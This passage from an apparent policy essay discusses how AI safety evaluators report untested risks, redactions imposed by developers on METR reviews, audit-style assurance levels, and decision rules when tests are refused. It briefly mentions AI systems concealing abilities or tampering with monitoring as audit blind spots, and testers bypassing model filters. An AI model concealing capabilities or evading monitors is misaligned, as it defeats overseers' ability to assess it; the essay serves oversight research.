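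The Canadian and network guidance both draw on NIST AI 800-2, from the American standards agency. The network takes three design principles from it: making results comparable, matching real conditions of use and controlling cost. ISED refers to it for good practice in disclosure. Neither cites it on how to report tests that couldn't be run.

Brundage and colleagues want a section on scope that lists any risks or information the auditor excluded and gives the reasons, such as limited resources, inapplicability or denial of access.

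| Guidance | What evaluators should report | Tests that couldn't run |
|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 | Identity, scope, limits on access and publication, conflicts of interest | Partly, through the limits on access |
| OpenAI | Claim, content, system, budget, elicitation, validity checks | No |
| ISED | Purpose, methods, system, limitations, conflicts of interest | Only as a general limitation |
| International network | Scope, excluded aspects, settings, uncertainty | Only as an excluded aspect |
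| Brundage and colleagues | Scope, exclusions, assurance level, conclusions, reasoning, recommendations | Yes, with the reason |

A standard template could close most of these gaps by requiring one line for tests that didn't run. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* records that the network's members agree that templates are useful and that evaluators should describe each evaluation separately. They have not agreed on how flexible templates should be. A "not run" line seems a good candidate for the fixed part, since every evaluator can fill it in, even if only with "none".

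### Risks that nobody planned to test

A list of tests that were not run includes only tests that somebody planned. Reuel and colleagues (2025) studied who evaluates the social impacts of AI. According to a summary by Adan and colleagues, they found that people and organisations from the Global South are consistently underrepresented, both as evaluators and as subjects of evaluation. Effects on these groups can therefore go unexamined without any report listing a test of them as "not run".

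The people who know which tests are missing may lack the means to run them. Adan and colleagues describe a 2025 joint testing exercise in which Kenyan researchers wrote tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and there is no record of the Kenyan institute running any models itself.

Evaluators can describe the limits of what they tested, even though they can't list everything they didn't think of. If they write "We tested only in English, with requests written by people in Britain and the United States" rather than just "We tested for bias", a company in Nairobi can see that the results may not apply to its customers.

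### Who could redact or block the report

A company can influence a report by removing evidence, stopping publication or withdrawing before there is anything to publish. Companies had different combinations of these powers over METR's 2026 reports.

| Report | What the company could do | What METR could tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, May | Redact or anonymise its own non-public information, or withdraw silently before approving any | Whether redactions mattered greatly to the conclusions |
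| GPT-5.6 Sol, June | Block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information | That OpenAI had this right, and how its review went |
| AI research at Anthropic, November | Redact any non-public information, but not the overall conclusions | Whether Anthropic had redacted anything, and whether the findings depended on it |

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with the company on what it could disclose, and then wrote the public report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it.

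The public report opens with a statement that the companies removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where noted. This is useful, but it depends on METR's judgement of what was important. METR acknowledges that companies removed some interesting supporting details without a note in the text. It also set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions, and it left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

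The option to leave silently creates a larger problem. Suppose six companies join such a project, and two leave after reading worrying private reports. The public report would cover only the four with better results, and readers could not tell that any had left. METR offered the option to maintain good relationships with the companies, and some might not have joined without it. But even a company that stayed could use the possibility of leaving as leverage. Publishing the number of companies that started would reveal whether any had dropped out, and naming them at the start would be better.

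OpenAI had more formal power over METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Its communications and legal team had to approve the post. METR understood informally that the team would check only for confidential information, and METR did not change its conclusions or tone as a result of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

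That warning was necessary even though OpenAI did not use its power to change the conclusions. But readers see such a warning only if the company approves publication of the report. An evaluator can partly solve this by announcing the evaluation and its publication terms before testing starts, so that readers can ask why if no report appears.

Redactions also don't account for all the evidence that readers can't see. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, it received the five passages that the company had removed from the public version, and answers to more than two dozen questions. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR also used a non-public supplement with monitoring results and details of a staff survey. Because evidence in a separate document leaves no redaction marks in the published report, an evaluator should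 disclose whether its conclusions rely on any non-public evidence, even if nobody redacted anything.

### The dispute over the Anthropic assessment

METR's study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic led to a public argument over control of publication. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic redacted even the detailed description of METR's access. METR instead published a summary of its access, which included internal benchmark scores, figures on computing power, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. In a few cases, Anthropic also withheld relevant information from METR because it considered the information too sensitive.

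Information that METR never saw limits what it can conclude, while evidence it saw but couldn't publish limits how well others can check its conclusion. If a report covers both with "some information was confidential," readers can't tell whether the evaluator had enough evidence.

*Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, published by uncutnews.ch, reprints METR's redaction summary in German. The summary refers readers to a table of the important evidence that METR could and couldn't discuss. METR explained that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. It also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the public had to rely on METR's judgement far more than was ideal.

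An evaluator is easier to trust when the undisclosed evidence clearly supports one conclusion. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's own staff disagreed on some points and that redactions limited how it could present more detailed estimates. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Outside researchers with the full evidence might have reached a different estimate within that range. Without it, they could still examine one published finding, that benchmark scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

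In the statement that ETV Bharat carried, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish wrote that METR was completely independent in reaching its conclusions, and he acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that helping other developers go faster would worsen the risks METR was worried about. Thezvi praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation but wanted fewer redactions, and urged Congress to obtain the full report, by subpoena if necessary.

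McCandlish's argument doesn't show that the company being assessed should decide which details to remove. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. The public would get a summary that the auditor confirms is fair, and an arbitrator would settle disagreements over redactions. This would protect Anthropic's methods from competitors while letting someone outside the company check whether each redaction was necessary.

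Adan and colleagues count the freedom to publish without restriction as part of an evaluator's independence. By that standard, even the better of these arrangements gave METR only partial independence. Anthropic's newer access tiers don't fully resolve this, since evaluators in the first tier need approval to publish and those in the second must accept redactions.

### What financial auditors do

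Financial auditors have detailed rules for what to write when they can't get the evidence they need. *International Standard on Auditing 705 (Revised)*, here in the copy from the South African regulator IRBA, distinguishes between finding a problem and being unable to look for one. It also distinguishes effects that are only "material", meaning important enough to matter, from effects that are both material and "pervasive". Pervasive effects spread through the accounts, involve a substantial part of them or are fundamental to understanding them.

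| What the auditor found | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The accounts are wrong | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor couldn't get enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

An auditor who issues a qualified opinion accepts the accounts "except for" a specific matter, while one who issues a disclaimer gives no opinion on them. The auditor must explain why evidence was missing, and may not soften a qualified opinion with phrases such as "subject to", which are too weak under the standard. IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 705* (2026), the current Irish version, has the same three types of modified opinion.

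If managers restrict an audit after it has begun, the auditor must ask them to remove the restriction. If they refuse, the auditor normally tells the people who oversee the managers, such as the board, and looks for another way to get the evidence. A missing procedure doesn't count as a limitation if a different one provides enough evidence. If no other procedure does and the possible effects are pervasive, the auditor should withdraw if possible, and otherwise disclaim an opinion.

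An AI evaluator could follow almost the same steps. After the developer refused to share the model's weights, the evaluator with forty tests could have asked again, raised the refusal with the company's board and looked for a black-box test of the same claim. If these steps failed, it could have given a qualified conclusion: "The product met our standard for direct requests. We express no opinion on what the model could do after retraining."

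The accounting categories fit less well when a missing test concerns a catastrophic risk. An error in one small account often has little effect on the financial statements as a whole, but one missing safety test can outweigh dozens of passes, as the severity weights showed. Evaluators should therefore judge a gap by how much harm it could leave undetected, rather than by how much of the suite is missing.

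The rules on partial opinions also need changing for AI evaluations. An auditor who disclaims an opinion on the accounts as a whole generally can't approve individual items in the same report, because the approval would contradict the disclaimer. But a safety suite can cover largely unrelated risks, so reliable results on political bias remain useful even if nobody could test for dangerous biological knowledge. An evaluator can avoid the contradiction by giving a separate conclusion for each risk and no overall verdict on whether the model is safe.

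Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification. ISA 705, which they cite as a precedent, supports a more cautious approach. An auditor needs sufficient evidence that the accounts are wrong before giving an adverse opinion, so a refusal alone leads to a qualified opinion or a disclaimer. The auditor may also reconsider the risk of fraud. Similarly, an evaluator may become more suspicious when a company refuses to share weights, but the refusal can't establish that a retrained model would be dangerous.

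Auditors also have stronger backing. If an auditor withdraws because of a restriction, professional or legal rules may require it to tell regulators or the company's owners. In METR's May pilot, the companies were the ones that could withdraw, and they could do so without telling anybody.

### AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose that each report also state how confident readers can be in its conclusions. They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of leading AI developers.

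| Level | Typical length | Typical access | What the audit could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, reasoning, token probabilities, filters on or off | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation; deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access, internal records, interviews across the company | Problems outside the sampled areas; sophisticated fraud |
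| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models and authority to examine any decision | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and short-notice inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion |

In January 2026, they considered only AAL-1 immediately achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by mid-year. The two highest levels still needed technical research. They roughly estimated that AAL-1 would cost $300,000–600,000 and AAL-2 $1 million or more.

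The last column is especially useful because it shows readers what a clean report can't rule out. The evaluator with forty tests had only an ordinary customer's interface, so it had less access than is typical even for AAL-1. It could write "below AAL-1" at the top of its report so that readers would know not to treat the report as a full audit.

But a single level for the whole report can hide an important gap. An auditor might spend months inside a company and interview dozens of staff, but not be allowed to retrain the model. "AAL-2" would describe most of that work accurately, yet the auditor would have no evidence about retraining. The report still needs to list the tests that were not run and, ideally, give a separate level for each conclusion.

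The levels also describe the auditor's confidence, which may be much higher than a reader's. METR spent eleven weeks on its Anthropic assessment and had internal data and interviews, so its evidence resembled AAL-2 in several ways. Readers of the redacted version had far less evidence, and they needed to know how much METR had seen and how much of that they could check.

For AAL-1, Brundage and colleagues suggest a sample conclusion that first states that the evaluators had three weeks and API access, then says "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks." This is much better than "no evidence of risk was found", because readers learn how long the evaluators looked and by what means. It would be even better if it included the number of attempts and the strongest method they used, since an AAL-1 audit can easily miss abilities that are difficult to draw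 out.

### When the details are secret or dangerous

ISED recommends that public reports leave out test questions that contain dangerous information, methods for getting around safeguards, and enough of the test questions to stop developers from training on them. It says that the developer may need the full details of a weakness to fix it, that trusted bodies such as government institutes can receive sensitive material under controls, and that the public should get enough to understand the result without being able to repeat an attack.

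Evaluators can usually describe a dangerous test without publishing it. If the test is a set of questions about pathogens, they can report how many questions there were, who wrote them and how experts checked them, and perhaps include a few harmless examples. If the test is an attack that got past a model's filters, they can publish a statement such as "Our testers got around the filters for most requests about cyberattacks. The developer has the method and had not fixed the problem by 20 March."

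Naming an untested area can occasionally help attackers too. If evaluators write that nobody has tested the filters in Hungarian, attackers may try Hungarian. The evaluators could tell the developer first and, until somebody has tested the filters in Hungarian, publish only "we did not test the filters in every language the product supports." This is less precise, but it still keeps readers from assuming that the tests covered every language.

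Refused access is much easier to disclose. "We asked to fine-tune the model and the developer refused" reveals nothing about the model's design and nothing useful to an attacker. A developer that wants to remove such a sentence is probably protecting its reputation, so before an evaluation starts, evaluators should secure the right to publish refusals.

Protecting trade secrets sometimes requires removing more, as in METR's Anthropic assessment. An evaluator that can't publish a figure may be able to give a range or, failing that, name the kind of evidence and say whether it made the conclusion more or less worrying. If even that would reveal too much, the evaluator can still report that the developer removed evidence and whether the conclusion depends on it. METR secured the right to disclose both facts in its agreement with Anthropic. An evaluator that can't get permission to disclose them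 should reconsider whether to put its name on the report.

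## Deciding what to do with an incomplete evaluation

The evaluator with forty tests can publish an accurate report that marks its five retraining tests "not run", but somebody still has to decide whether to release the model, buy it or allow it on the market. If the model stays on sale while everybody waits for more evidence, the effect is the same as if it had passed.

### Four defaults for an open question

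A default is a rule for what to do when a test has no clear result. It affects the decision but not the verdict, so a regulator can withhold approval because a test never ran, while the record still shows "not run" rather than "fail".

| Default | Who has to produce evidence | What it encourages developers to do | What it encourages evaluators to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat it as a pass | Anyone who thinks the model is dangerous | Refuse tests the model might fail | Settle for the tests they can easily get |
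| Treat it as a fail | The developer | Grant access, or argue that the test doesn't apply | Ask for more access than they need |
| Delay | The developer, who also pays for the wait | Offer access early | Take their time |
| Approve with limits until a fixed date | Critics before that date, the developer after it | Accept the limits, then press for renewal | Work on the tests that renewal depends on |

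A hypothetical test catches 80% of dangerous models and clears 90% of safe ones. If a missing result counts as a pass, a developer with a dangerous model has an 80% chance of failing if it grants access and no chance if it refuses. Even a developer with a safe model does better by refusing, because the test would wrongly fail that model 10% of the time. If a missing result counts as a fail, both developers do better by granting access.

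Treating every gap as a fail would be unfair, though. The evaluator with forty tests never requested access for three of them, and the developer shouldn't be penalized for that. A hostile evaluator could also block any model by planning a test that nobody knows how to run, such as one that verifies the absence of hidden objectives. The rule works better if the regulator lists the required tests in advance and fails a model only for gaps that the developer could have closed.

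Delay makes most sense when the missing test could finish soon. Both the evaluator and the developer then need a deadline, since an evaluator that loses nothing by waiting has little reason to hurry.

### How a missing result changes the probability

Imagine 1,000 models, of which 100 have a certain dangerous capability. Before any testing, the probability that a given model has it is 10%. Suppose also that developers of dangerous models refuse access 60% of the time and other developers 30% of the time. The table uses these numbers and the same test as before.

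| What the decision-maker learns | Dangerous models | Safe models | Probability of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test didn't run, for an unrelated reason | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| The model passed | 20 | 810 | 2.4% |
| The model failed | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| The developer refused access | 60 | 270 | 18% |

Treating a missing test as a pass therefore understates the danger about fourfold if a power cut stopped the test, and more than sevenfold if the developer refused to allow it.

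A developer's decision to grant access is also evidence. With these refusal rates, 40 dangerous models and 630 safe ones would remain available for testing, which lowers the probability that a model is dangerous to 6% before the test starts. A pass would then lower it to 1.4%. The 2.4% figure applies when the developer had no choice about access.

### When the developer had a good reason to refuse

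Developers often have legitimate reasons to refuse, such as protecting the weights from theft. The 30% refusal rate for safe models already allows for this, but the real rate could be much higher. What matters is the ratio of the two rates:

odds of danger after a refusal = odds before × (refusal rate for dangerous models ÷ refusal rate for safe models)

| Developers of dangerous models refuse | Other developers refuse | Probability of danger after a refusal |
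|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 40% |
| 60% | 30% | 18% |
| 60% | 50% | 12% |
| 60% | 60% | 10% |
| 30% | 60% | 5% |

If security is the only reason anybody refuses, the two rates are equal and a refusal provides no evidence about the model. The decision-maker is then back at 10%, which is four times the figure after a pass, even if the reason for refusing is a good one. The pattern in the last row could occur if developers who find something alarming are keener to have outside help.

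These rates are invented, and a decision-maker will have to guess the real ones from the developer's past behavior. A company that has always refused to share its models' weights is probably following a general policy, so the rates are close to equal. If a company let evaluators fine-tune its last three models but refuses for the fourth, the rates in the first row may be closer to the real ones.

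Offering a substitute that meets the security concern is a good way to learn more. Suppose the developer has refused to hand over the weights, which puts the probability that the model is dangerous at 18%. The evaluator then offers to run the test on the developer's own machines. If developers of dangerous models decline this offer half the time and others decline it 10% of the time, a second refusal raises the probability to 53%. If the developer accepts and the model passes a test as accurate as the original, the probability falls to 2.7%. A developer with real security concerns and a safe model can therefore restore nearly all the reassurance lost through its first refusal.

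### Weighing the possible mistakes

A probability doesn't settle the decision until somebody judges how bad each mistake would be. Say that releasing a dangerous model is 20 times as bad as permanently withholding a safe one, and count the second mistake as a loss of 1. At a 10% probability of danger, the expected losses are:

| Action | Calculation | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Release without limits | 0.1 × 20 | 2.00 |
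| Withhold for good | 0.9 × 1 | 0.90 |
| Run the test, then follow the result | 0.02 × 20 + 0.09 × 1 | 0.49, plus the cost of waiting |
| Release with limits that prevent 90% of the harm and lose a fifth of the benefit | 0.1 × 20 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 | 0.38 |

Waiting for the test is better than withholding the model as long as the loss from the delay is less than 0.41, or about two fifths of the loss from never releasing a safe model. Releasing the model with limits is better still here, but only because the limits are assumed to prevent 90% of the harm. If they prevented less than 64%, withholding the model would be better. An evaluator with black-box access can often test the limits, for example by attacking the filters, even when it can't test the model without them.

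With a harm ratio of 20, unlimited release makes sense only below a probability of 4.8% (1 ÷ 21), so neither a refused test nor one stopped by a power cut would justify it. With a ratio of 5, the cut-off is 17%. The decision-maker would then release a model whose test failed to run for an unrelated reason. After a refusal, it would release the model if safe developers refuse 50% of the time and withhold it if they refuse 30% of the time. The objection about security can therefore change the decision, but only when the cut-off lies between the probabilities that those two refusal rates produce.

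### Stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic announced stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025 (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*), without having established that the model needed them. The safeguards were meant for models that could significantly help people with a basic science background make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic wrote in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it "could not rule out the need" for the stricter standard, ASL-3. Opus 4 had done clearly better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on some weapons-related tests, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried before.

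*Activating ASL3 Protections* says that Anthropic's policy required the higher safeguards for any model that reached a threshold, and also for any model that the company had not yet determined to be sufficiently far below it. If the question was still open, the higher safeguards therefore applied by default. This default was practical because the model could still be released and Anthropic had started preparing the safeguards after launching Sonnet 3.7. The main additions were classifiers that block dangerous conversations, at first only about biological weapons, and limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model weights. The safeguards required some extra computing and blocked some requests from legitimate users.

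Anthropic reserved the right to remove the protections if Opus 4 turned out to be below the threshold, but it didn't set a date for deciding. The precaution became permanent, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) commits the company to maintaining or improving the ASL-3 protections. By September 2026, Anthropic had judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help somebody with a basic technical background make a known weapon. Acting before the evidence was conclusive gave the company over a year of practice with safeguards that its later models needed.

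To release Opus 4 under ASL-3, Anthropic also had to conclude that the model didn't need the next level, ASL-4. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that the company had promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, but had now ruled out the need for ASL-4 without publicly defining it in its policy. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that a 2024 revision had replaced the 2023 policy. Even so, outsiders can't check Anthropic's conclusion without a public definition of ASL-4.

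### Claude Opus 4.6 and the staff survey

In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of its threshold of fully automating an entry-level researcher's work. It based this mainly on staff judgement and the survey of 16 employees described earlier. It reported that none of the 16 thought the model could replace such a researcher within three months, even with better tools.

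The employees had first answered differently. Anthropic disclosed that 11 had called replacement unlikely, 3 had thought it likely with three months of improvements, and 2 had thought it already possible. Some of those last five had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this, so the company contacted all five. Each had either had an easier or different threshold in mind or became more pessimistic on reflection. Checking puzzling answers is reasonable, but Anthropic describes no similar check of the other 11, and following up with only the five could lower the number who thought replacement likely or possible but could not raise it.

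The survey also had no preset limit for ruling out the threshold. Even if the 16 had been a random sample, a count of zero would be compatible with up to 17% of technical staff believing that the model could do the job (1 − 0.05^(1/16)). The employees' estimates of how much the model raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%.

Other evidence pointed towards danger. On a task to make code run faster, the model achieved a 427-fold speedup with an experimental set of tools, compared with 190-fold with the standard set. Anthropic had estimated that a 300-fold speedup would take a human expert about 40 hours. The company called its case "more tenuous than for any previous model". Apollo Research had declined to give a formal assessment of the model's alignment.

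Anthropic acted more cautiously than its verdict required. If Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold, the policy would have required ASL-3 security and a written case that the risks from misaligned goals were acceptable. The model already had the security, and Anthropic wrote the case anyway so that compliance wouldn't depend on such a subjective judgement. But it published the case on February 10, after releasing the model, so outsiders couldn't examine it beforehand.

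### METR's review in May 2026

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research in any domain was very low. In its review, published in May, METR wrote: "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." METR objected that the report's staff survey was small, that its answer options were too coarse, and that people find such questions hard to answer accurately. The argument also did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

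METR also found that Anthropic's summary had counted one missing survey answer as a "no". This is a small example of the pass default, because the summary treated an employee's unknown view as reassuring.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone, but by May it also had results from its own evaluations, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key research domain. Some of this evidence existed only because people had been using the model for three months, so Anthropic couldn't have relied on it in February. A regulator reviewing such a decision should ask what the developer knew at the time, because otherwise a developer that got lucky with several releases would appear to have good judgement.

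### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic changed its own default in the same month. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the earlier rule, which was to stop training a model that reached a certain threshold unless the company could be certain the model was safe. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that rule. One executive defended the change by saying that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

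The current policy still puts the burden of proof on developers, who should make a "strong argument" that the risks are contained. But Anthropic presents this as a recommendation for the whole industry and doesn't promise to meet it alone. Its commitment to delay development until it has such an argument applies in narrower circumstances, for instance when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments a company wouldn't follow, but warns that other developers may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. A strict default hurts a company most when it adopts one alone, which is a good reason for a regulator to set one for everybody.

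The new policy has a threshold for AI-driven acceleration of AI research. A company meets it if it observes or expects progress in AI capabilities at twice the baseline rate, and if automation could plausibly account for much of the increase. Twice the baseline rate means two years of ordinary progress in one year, so if capabilities usually improved ninefold in a year, they would improve 81-fold at the doubled rate.

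On November 10, 2026, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met this threshold. It based the determination on its overall pace of progress and on "what we expect from future models", not on what its current models had shown. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how quickly the company's position had changed. On October 26, the company warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. On November 2, it admitted that this had already happened. On November 9, it stated in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The system card and the November 10 filing are compatible, because the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the company's overall progress.

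Acting on expectations makes sense when the evidence arrives late. By the time benchmark scores show faster progress, the research behind it is finished, and a company that waits for proof is treating the open question as a pass. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows how close a judgement based on observation could be. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, figures in the private version of Anthropic's August report implied an acceleration of 1.97 times, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then.

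A forecast is harder for outsiders to check than a measurement. The filing doesn't identify the future models or state how much acceleration Anthropic expects, or when, and Anthropic's redactions to METR's wider assessment included forecasts. It is also unclear what the determination obliges the company to do. The policy requires outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a model that crosses the threshold, but the filing doesn't name such a model. Anthropic's other plans at this threshold include logging all critical AI development work and using AI to search the logs for security threats.

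Anthropic did slow down later that month. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that the company had postponed the start of its next model's training from November to January, and would wait longer if its progress on safety and security was unsatisfactory. It used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, also announced a 14-day wait before new frontier models could help improve future ones, although he recommended 60 to 90 days. These delays serve a purpose, but Anthropic alone decides whether its progress is satisfactory.

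### Writing an approval with limits

For many incomplete evaluations, a limited approval is better than a plain yes or no. The forty-test evaluator's model gave no dangerous help in response to 300 direct requests about biological weapons, but nobody could test what it would do after retraining. A decision that fits this evidence might read:

> Customers may use Example-2 through the ordinary interface, with its filters on, until 1 September. They may not fine-tune it. This approval ends sooner if the developer changes the model or weakens the filters, or if somebody steals the weights. To renew it, the developer must let an outside evaluator run the five retraining tests by 1 August.

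Because the missing tests concern retraining, the approval forbids retraining but allows the use that the evaluator tested. This restriction doesn't remove the risk of theft, so whoever signs the approval should also want evidence about the developer's security.

The final sentence matters most because it moves the burden of proof to the developer on a known date. If the approver renews without the tests, developers will learn to ignore the date. A regulator can enforce the date by withdrawing permission, and the European Commission can also demand the missing access. A buyer has less power, but it can ask for a contract that lets it leave without penalty if the tests aren't run. When a developer approves its own model, somebody who doesn't answer to the team selling the model should control the renewal.

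None of these measures work for a model whose weights the developer plans to publish. Anyone who downloads the weights can remove the filters and retrain the model, and the developer can't recall the copies when an expiry date passes. The retraining tests therefore have to come before the release.
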